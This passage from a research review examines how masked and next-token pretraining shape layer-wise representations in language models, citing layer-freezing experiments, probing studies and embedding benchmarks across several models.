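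In French, the detour raised the average score by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one. The gains in English were 0.3 to 0.8 points. Most of the smaller French model's improvement came from document classification. On the two tasks that involved finding medical terms, it gained only 0.1 and 0.5 points.

Touchent and de la Clergerie located the cause by freezing parts of the 22-layer French model during the next-token phase. The benefit disappeared when they froze layers 0 to 7 but remained when they froze layers 8 to 14. In the lowest layers, the difference between the two versions' hidden states was more than nine times the difference produced by changing the random seed. This difference persisted even when the return to masked training was as long as the next-token phase.

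The 2019 hypothesis is compatible with these results because it concerns the top of the network. The final masked phase may repair any damage next-token prediction does there, while the lower layers keep what they learned. If so, next-token prediction isn't simply a worse pretraining objective. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute its benefit to having a label at every position. This explanation also doesn't depend on whether the top layer keeps the current token.

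### Results from individual layers

Frozen models allow a better test of the predictions about layers, because fine-tuning can't repair their top layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) computed text embeddings, single vectors representing whole texts, from LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The last layer always did worse than the best one, as the hypothesis predicts. But the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it, so the weakness seems concentrated at the very end rather than building up gradually as in the 2019 curve.

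These embeddings also don't depend on the identity of the current token. One of the methods prompts the model to sum up a sentence in one word and takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That token is the same for every sentence, so losing its identity removes no information about the sentence.

According to *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), earlier work found that intermediate layers often beat the final one across 32 embedding tasks. In the recent left-to-right models that Rizwan and colleagues probed, token identity was hardest to read in roughly the middle half of the network. If the same holds for the models in the embedding tests, the result doesn't support the hypothesis, because layers with poorly readable tokens can produce some of the best embeddings. That makes sense for tasks about meaning, where it helps if "big" and "large"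 have similar vectors.

Masked models can have a weak final layer too. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used linear probes to predict properties of words, such as how concrete or emotional they are, from the hidden states of masked and left-to-right models. The final layer rarely gave the best predictions in either type. The masked encoders in *Give it Space!* also lost position information in their last layer.

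Further training can change which layer works best. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested models already trained to produce embeddings on finding documents from images of their pages. It always took the vector for the whole document from the final layer, but varied the layer that supplied the token vectors. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the score changed by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28, and the final layer was only 0.06 points below the best. For jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer was the best by more than 2.5 points. The fixed document vector probably reduces the differences between layers, but the final layer was not generally weaker in these models.

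None of these studies compares matched masked and left-to-right models layer by layer on the same tasks. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) covers 25 models but tests its left-to-right transformers only on multiple-choice questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and Weller and colleagues have matched models, but neither group measured token identity at any layer, so the link between keeping token identity and performing well is untested in the models best suited to studying it. Weller and colleagues have released more than 200 checkpoints, so other researchers could measure token identity in their matched Ettin models without training new ones.
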